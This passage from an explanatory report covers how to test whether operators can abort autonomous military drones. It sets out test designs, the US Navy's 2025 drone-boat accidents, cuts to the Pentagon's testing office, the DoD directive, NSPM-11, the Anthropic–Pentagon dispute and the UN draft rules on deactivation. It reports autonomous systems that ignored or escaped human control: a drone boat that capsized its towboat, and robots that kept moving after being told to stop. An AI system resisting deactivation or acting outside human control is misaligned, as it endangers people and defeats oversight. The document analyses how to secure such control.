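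This standard covers less than a commander would need. It deals mainly with the equipment, although ranges must also allow for the safety officer's reaction time when calculating how far a stray vehicle could travel. The weapon that troops receive may not include that equipment. *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems* (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025) describes a team that still builds termination units for test flights of an old anti-radar missile, the HARM. A perfect record for those units would not show whether a crew can call off a HARM in combat.

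### A test of the whole sequence

For the drone over the farmland, the abort circuit is probably the most reliable step. In the earlier estimate, most failures occurred because the operator missed the error or the command did not arrive. A test that starts when someone orders the operator to press the button leaves out both problems.

In a better test, operators work ordinary four-hour shifts with drones that carry no warhead. During some shifts, the testers make a drone treat a tractor as a tank, for instance by replacing the network's score with 0.87. Operators know this may happen, but not when. The trial succeeds only if the drone breaks off at a safe distance and doesn't attack the same tractor on its next pass. The testers then make conditions worse.

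| Condition | What the testers do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Hide one fault among many correct attacks, and leave some shifts without any | Operators who have stopped checking |
| Tiredness | Place some faults in the last hour of a night shift | Late reactions and wrong buttons |
| Jamming | Block the command but leave the video, then block both | Operators who wrongly think the abort arrived, and bad lost-link behaviour |
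| Several failures | Give three of ten drones the same fault within seconds | How many attacks one person can stop |
| Crew mistakes | Load a wrong key, or leave a drone in the wrong mode | Drones that reject their own operator, or start moving too early |

These trials don't have to number in the thousands, since the success rate will probably be far from 99%. If operators stop 20 of 40 surprise attacks, the true rate is probably between 35% and 65%, which is precise enough for a commander to know that the operator is a weak safeguard. At one fault per four-hour shift, 40 trials take 160 hours, plus the shifts without a fault.

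Testers should report results for each combination of conditions separately, because an average could hide one in which operators almost never succeed. If jamming, operator tiredness and multiple failures are each either present or absent, there are eight combinations, so 20 trials of each would total 160.

How much testing to repeat after a software change depends on the design. The Department of Defense directive requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. If a change affects how the weapon moves between operating states, such as from circling to attacking, the whole system may have to repeat operational testing. If the abort bypasses the network and engineers can show that an update did not change the abort's path, the old bench results still hold. The surprise trials still need repeating, because a retrained network makes different mistakes. If a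 trained component carries out the stop, engineers cannot assume that any earlier results still hold.

### What simulation can replace

The directive calls for automated tools, including simulation, whenever feasible. Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of aborts for every version at many speeds, heights and moments in an attack. Engineers can run the drone's software on an ordinary computer, or they can connect the real flight computer and receiver to simulated sensors. The second method also exposes faults in the electronics. Agte and colleagues describe both methods as part of qualifying termination systems that work without a ground command.

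Simulations can also include human operators. An operator at a real console may not be able to tell a simulated drone from a real one, so simulation is well suited to measuring how often operators notice a mistake. But operators may behave differently when they know that nobody can die.

A simulator can only produce failures that follow from what its makers put into it. If they model radio loss with distance but leave out trees, no simulated abort will fail because trees blocked the signal. The X-62A slightly exceeded its g-force limits because the real aircraft responded differently from what the equations predicted. Testers therefore need live flights to check the simulator. They could predict the results of 30 live aborts, including the height lost and the time taken, and then fly them. If the drone repeatedly loses 40 metres where the simulator predicted 20, testers can't rely on the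 thousands of simulated successes near the ground until someone corrects the model.

Simulators are also likely to leave out ordinary work around the weapon, such as towing, loading and switching it on, and one of the US Navy's accidents in 2025 began during such work.

### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy had trouble with drone boats in at least three exercises off California in 2025. Journalists have pieced together what happened, partly from unnamed sources.

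In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. Boats rejected their inputs, automatically idled and became a hazard to other vessels, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews towed them to shore through the night, finishing at 9 a.m. More than a dozen boats failed, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Four sailors wrote in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military, and sailors warned of safety violations and possible deaths. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

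These accounts do not establish why the boats rejected their inputs, so the fault could be in ordinary software, the link, the crew's procedures or, less plausibly, a trained component. The boats entered a state that is safe in the sense that an idling boat won't pursue anyone, but a dozen drifting boats endanger everyone else on the water, and a test of one boat would not have shown this.

Anduril says such problems are typical of weapons development and do not point to an underlying flaw. In a reply to Reuters that also covered its aerial drones, it called the failures "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and an intentional part of testing. A company that never sees a failure is probably testing too gently, but hundreds of tests with a few failures don't support a strong claim about reliability. If three of 300 tests failed, the company could claim with 95% confidence only that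 the system works at least about 97% of the time.

The second accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, as DefenseScoop first reported. A support boat was towing a GARC, a drone speedboat made by BlackSea Technologies, out to sea. The journalist Katrina Manson describes the accident in the book *Project Maven*, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes. Autonomy mode should have stayed off until the drone was far from shore, but an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock. L3Harris' autonomy software then followed its instruction to stay 80 metres away from all other objects. The drone was still tied to the towboat, so it presumably could not get that far away. It sped up, slowed down and swerved until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

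The drone then turned back and headed towards the overturned boat. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third crew pulled the first captain out about three minutes after the drone had started moving. The first captain had had no way to take control of the drone.

The crew's mistake triggered this accident, and the other cause seems to have been ordinary software. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this accident and the one in July both resulted from human error combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Neither account mentions a trained component. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company, and that it stands behind the safety of its product. Engineers later added a physical button to block such accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

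The lock had responded correctly to the command it received, so it would probably have passed a test on its own. A test with a deliberate crew mistake and a boat still on its tow rope could have shown that the crew could send the command by accident and that the captain had no way to stop the boat.

In July, a drone boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Reuters identified the boats as made by Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat appears to continue on its course after the impact, which suggests nobody had stopped it by then. Software apparently caused the first boat to stall, but we don't know whether that software was trained or programmed, or whether the second boat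 failed to detect the first, detected it and did not turn, or followed a bad order. Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. According to Manson, the people behind the Pentagon's drone-buying programme were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel.

The three incidents are better evidence about testing than about trained software. They show failures in switching modes, in connecting products from several companies, and in giving the nearest person a way to stop the system. Nobody has published the number of override attempts, so the incidents can't be used to estimate how often overrides work. The Pentagon has not yet released the 2026 results of its competition for voice-controlled swarms, and official test reports have become harder to find.

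### The Pentagon's testing office

Those reports come from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Its independence matters because manufacturers and armed services both have reasons to want a weapon to pass. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, the law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests, and the results go directly to the defence secretary and Congress. An independent assessment helps in disputes like the sailors' complaint about Anduril's representatives.

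In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, so the Pentagon has reversed part of the cut. The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing, cancellations and mergers, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

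There were about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts, and there are almost four now. The increase would have been larger if the list of programmes had not shrunk so much. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halted support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months.

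Hegseth justified the cuts by arguing that the office did redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports that the order would save $300 million a year. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The armed services still run their own tests, and GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. There was also room for reform, since GAO reported in December 2025 that Pentagon policies for many weapons did not fully reflect good practice. That practice includes involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, both of which are needed for software that changes every few weeks.

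This is a good argument for changing how the office works, but a weaker one for removing half of its civilian posts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in an August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They added that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster buying route (the middle tier of acquisition). Staff at the testing office fear that the services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) also cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had partly triggered the cuts.

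By 31 July 2026, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. POGO has archived copies, but outsiders will find it harder to check new weapons if the office stops publishing.

The cuts matter for overrides because, under the Department of Defense directive, this office oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and directs retesting after changes. A weapon with a trained component may change far more often than a ship or a gun, and someone must decide which trials to repeat for each new version. The directive requires rigorous tests whether or not the office oversees the weapon. But for a drone that is not on the list, the service that wants to buy it would also decide whether 20 successful aborts are enough.

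## What military policy and treaty drafts require

The Department of Defense directive, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 and the draft rules that governments have discussed at the United Nations mostly list abilities that a weapon should have, such as letting its operators deactivate it. None of them sets a minimum number of successful aborts. An assessor can often turn a required ability into a test, but then has to choose the passing mark.

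### What the US directive requires

| Requirement in the 2023 directive | A possible test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits ends it or asks the operator | Jam the link, falsify the position or let the time run out | How often it may fail |
| Trained operators have clear procedures for deactivating functions, and can see the system's status | Time the operators | Whether the command has to get through jamming |
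| People can disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behaviour | Plant faults during ordinary shifts | What this means for a weapon without a link |
| Tests after a change confirm that critical safety features are no worse | Run the same tests on both versions | How large a difference matters |
| Before fielding, tests show that people can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Plant a fault and time the repair | How fast is fast enough |

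The rule on limits is easiest to check when the limits are numbers, such as a four-by-four-kilometre block and two hours. But it also covers other constraints that match the commander's intentions. The commander of the drone over the farmland did not intend to attack tractors, and nothing the drone measures would show that it is attacking them.

Testers can check the deactivation procedures by watching operators use them, but a drone that passes this test in a quiet field could be unreachable near the front. Its makers could not simply blame the enemy, because the directive counts jamming, decoys and human error among the causes of failure. Still, the tests only have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon is robust enough, whereas US test ranges require a reliability of 0.999 from a flight termination system. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for research priorities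 that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the Pentagon may have numbers for particular weapons, but outsiders can't easily find out. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson as saying the Pentagon could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon.

The directive also leaves unclear whether every autonomous weapon needs an override. It treats operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that the Pentagon may approve others that nobody can override. But it also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. A drone without a communications link could have only automatic stops, and the attack on the tractor would not trigger them. An assessor would have to decide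 which passage takes priority.

The repair requirement is the most relevant to trained components. For any weapon with AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. For weapons that need senior approval, tests must also have shown that reprogramming is quick enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" discovered later.

The directive gives no number of days, but an assessor could work one out. Suppose a unit flies *m* missions a day, a share *q* of them end in a wrong attack because of the fault, and the commander will accept at most *h* such attacks before the repair arrives. The repair then has to take no longer than

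*h* / (*m* × *q*) days.

If a unit runs 20 missions a day, 1% of them end in a wrong attack, and it tolerates one wrong attack, the repair can take at most 5 days. If the repair took 12 days, as retraining and installation do for the Navy's mine-hunting drones, the unit could expect 2.4 wrong attacks. A commander who grounds the drones within an hour can wait longer for the repair, so testers should time quick restrictions like this as well as the repair.

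Such a test cannot show that engineers could correct "any" behaviour, because they might fix the tractor error in four days and be unable to fix a different one. The measured time should also include the time the new version takes to pass the old tests. Otherwise, a maker could meet the deadline with a repair that makes the drone attack buses.

### Exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. In the second review, officials verify how quickly the weapon can be reprogrammed. They also verify that somebody is monitoring its surroundings, input data and use for changes that could reveal distribution shift.

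The directive requires a new review if a changed weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what officials approved. If engineers retrain the drone to leave tractors alone, its mission stays the same but millions of its parameters change. If that counts as a substantial difference, the corrected version has to wait for senior officials to approve it, while the faulty version is already approved. Otherwise, the retrained network can fly under the old approval with unknown regressions. The directive gives no measure of substantial difference, though one could be an agreed limit on negative flips, which are cases the old network got right and the new one gets wrong.

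Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming

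The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew under missile attack needs a fast weapon and can usually switch it off. But Patriot is this kind of weapon, and its crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons would also let the loitering drone skip the review if an operator approved each attack. Its network would still misclassify the tractor as a tank, and the operator would be the main protection against that error.

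These weapons still have to meet the design rules and pass the ordinary tests. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. The drone speedboat that capsized its towboat in 2025 was apparently unarmed, so the directive would not have covered it. The directive may also not cover software that recommends targets. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that merges sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

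In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The design rules and tests still apply, so a weapon fielded under a waiver should still have a way to deactivate it. But senior officials would not have verified this, or how quickly the weapon can be reprogrammed. A bill listed by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. An assessor could easily check whether this was done, although notifying Congress would not make the weapon easier to stop.

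### The presidential memorandum and the missing update

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI, on 5 June 2026. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure that the AI they adopt is controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed".

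This definition covers aborting an attack, grounding a fleet and retraining a network. It is hard to measure, because action "as needed" might mean within two seconds or within two months. The part about monitoring is more useful to an assessor. If a force sends out drones without a link and never learns what they hit, it cannot monitor their outcomes, and the weapon fails the definition whatever threshold the assessor prefers. The memorandum also ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by early October. Those methods might contain the missing thresholds, but officials may classify them.

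The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The directive was first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so annual reviews would be a much faster schedule. No new version had become public by early December 2026. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but outsiders have only the 2023 text and cannot tell what has changed.

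The update would also have to cover a new organisation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to unite its drone efforts under one command by 1 October 2027 and is seeking powers for it like those of an armed service. The 2023 directive makes the military departments, special operations command and defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons. If the new command buys its own drones, someone will have to decide who tests their overrides.

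Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, doubted that 90 days was enough. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing US troops. He also warned that an enemy could trigger accidents involving hastily fielded systems so that other countries would close their bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* later in June.

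A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried than Gallego about the update because he expected the military to want reliable weapons. He still wanted Congress to require human judgement about the use of force by law.

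Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved provisions on military AI in the Senate version of the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, they would ban the use of AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the bill does not explain. They would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share safety test results with Congress. The incident reports would be the most useful for judging overrides because they could finally provide a count of failures, although calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts. The full Senate had not yet considered the bill when NOTUS described it in June, and committee approval alone does not bind the Pentagon.

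### Whether a company may hold the switch

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Companies may not make important changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

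The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove its contract's safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. According to Arms Control Today, the Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that no US technology firm of this prominence had faced before, including labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

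Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary. The Pentagon held that the military, not its suppliers, decides how to use a lawful tool. The defence official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Losing a model in the middle of a campaign would also be a practical problem for a force that relies on it heavily. Claude had reportedly helped to organise about 1,000 strikes in the first day of the war with Iran.

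Both arguments have some force. The robots that kept moving when researchers told them not to are a reason for caution about putting large models in charge of weapons, although those were different models doing household tasks. But a company answers to its owners, not to voters, and it may know little about the operation it is restricting. A ban in a contract also doesn't protect the farmer once a drone is in the air. The dispute was about whether the military may build certain weapons with Claude, and nobody proposed that Anthropic's staff watch the video and abort an attack.

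How much control a company has in practice depends on where its software runs. If a model that interprets spoken orders runs on the company's own servers, the company can cut off access or replace the model overnight. But it can't stop a frozen network running on a drone's own processor unless it has built in an expiry date or a remote command. A company can also train a language model to refuse certain requests, and the model keeps that training wherever it runs.

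If a company could disable its drones, an enemy who broke into the company could disable them all at once, so there is a good security reason to deny it that ability. But the company may be the first to discover a fault. Suppose its engineers find on a Friday evening that the latest version attacks tractors. Under NSPM-11 they must not be able to disable the drones themselves, so they have to reach an official who can ground them. The Patriot office's vague warning in 1991 shows how badly such a message can fail. A contract could reduce this risk by naming an officer who is always on call and has the authority to act on the company's warning.

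Compliance with this rule is easier to test than compliance with most others. The assessor can ask who holds the cryptographic keys for new software, and whether a drone accepts an update that only the company has signed. Company engineers can also try to disable a test drone. However, nobody can fully rule out a hidden trigger inside a trained network.

### The UN draft on deactivation and self-modification

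Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, worked on a draft that might become the basis for new rules. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) is the version of 18 December 2025, which the group had accepted provisionally. Two of its clauses deal with correction, and both begin with "States should" rather than "States must".

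Under the deactivation clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon "in a timely manner" and/or that it has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no radio and a fuze that stops working when the battery runs flat would comply, even though nobody could call off its attack on the tractor. An assessor can confirm that a mechanism exists, but the draft sets no time by which it has to work.

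Under the other clause, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A frozen model cannot do this by learning. For a drone that learns in flight, the assessor could compare its settings before and after a mission. That comparison might miss the more important change, because the permitted area, time and target class could all stay the same while the network starts classifying tractors as armoured vehicles. To catch this, testers would have to run the same set of pictures through the drone before it leaves and after it returns, and set a limit on how far the scores may move. They could not run the second test on a drone that destroyed itself in its attack.

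The draft also calls for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies and selects targets. That would presumably cover many retrained networks, but "significantly" leaves the same gap as "substantially" in the US directive.

### Control throughout an operation

At their last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the United Nations' governmental experts argued about how long human control must continue. Ireland proposed that people must keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon is operating. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records the reactions.

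Singapore's delegation called this proposal unworkable. It understood the proposal as a demand for constant human control, which it considered contradictory for an autonomous weapon and impossible in practice. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person probably has no time to intervene meaningfully.

Norway answered that the wording did not require constant direct control. If the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care for civilians in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. This duty may require commanders to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a decision before launch would not always be enough.

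Singapore is right about a single engagement that lasts a few seconds, as research on reaction times suggests. But an operation usually lasts much longer. A ship's gun may stay in automatic mode for an hour and fire for only ten seconds. During the rest of the hour, the crew can switch the mode off, for example when an airliner approaches. Under Norway's reading, the Irish proposal is workable even for air defence.

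Testers can also measure the capacity as the share of a mission during which a command would arrive and take effect in time. They should not rely on the figure for the whole mission, however. Suppose a drone makes ten attacks in two hours, and nobody can stop it in the last 12 seconds of each. It is out of control for 120 of 7,200 seconds, or 1.7% of the mission, but it kills people during those seconds. The share of attack time alone would be more informative, and is 40% if each attack takes 30 seconds.

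Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If the rules demanded only care, a diligent commander would satisfy them "whatever the system was capable of doing". The distinction matters for any such test because an assessor can test a weapon's capacity on a range, but can judge a commander's care only by reviewing each decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a middle position, that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack. It wanted the listed measures to be compulsory, and pointed out that they contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration. The Committee, Norway and Nigeria also asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of engagements that recent edits had removed. That limit would be easy to verify, because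 a programmed counter can stop the drone after three attacks until somebody renews its permission.

Israel regarded the list as a set of optional tools and opposed language that suggested continuous supervision. It also wanted to replace the rule that a human must carry out or authorise changes to the mission with a rule that the weapon must not change its mission in a way that would violate humanitarian law. Israel argued that lawful updates may happen within limits that people set earlier, which is reasonable for a drone that changes its route to avoid a jammer. But compliance with the new wording would be much harder to check. A log can record whether a person authorised a change, whereas judging whether the change would violate the law requires predicting the attacks that would follow.

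Human Rights Watch's statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep both clauses, which cover the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission.

### The September text and the November decision

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states at 128 and notes that the agreed text was not yet public. The group's chair later described the result as a requirement of control and human judgement, the word order that Israel had supported and Norway had been reluctant to accept. Türkiye stated its reading of the mission clause on the last day, so some form of that clause was still in the text a few hours before adoption. According to the United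 Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised, and did not mention deactivation.

At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that humans must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how.

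The treaty's members met in November to decide what to do with the text. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

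The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should have legal force (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026). The general law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but until states adopt binding rules, each government decides for itself how quickly its operators must be able to stop one.
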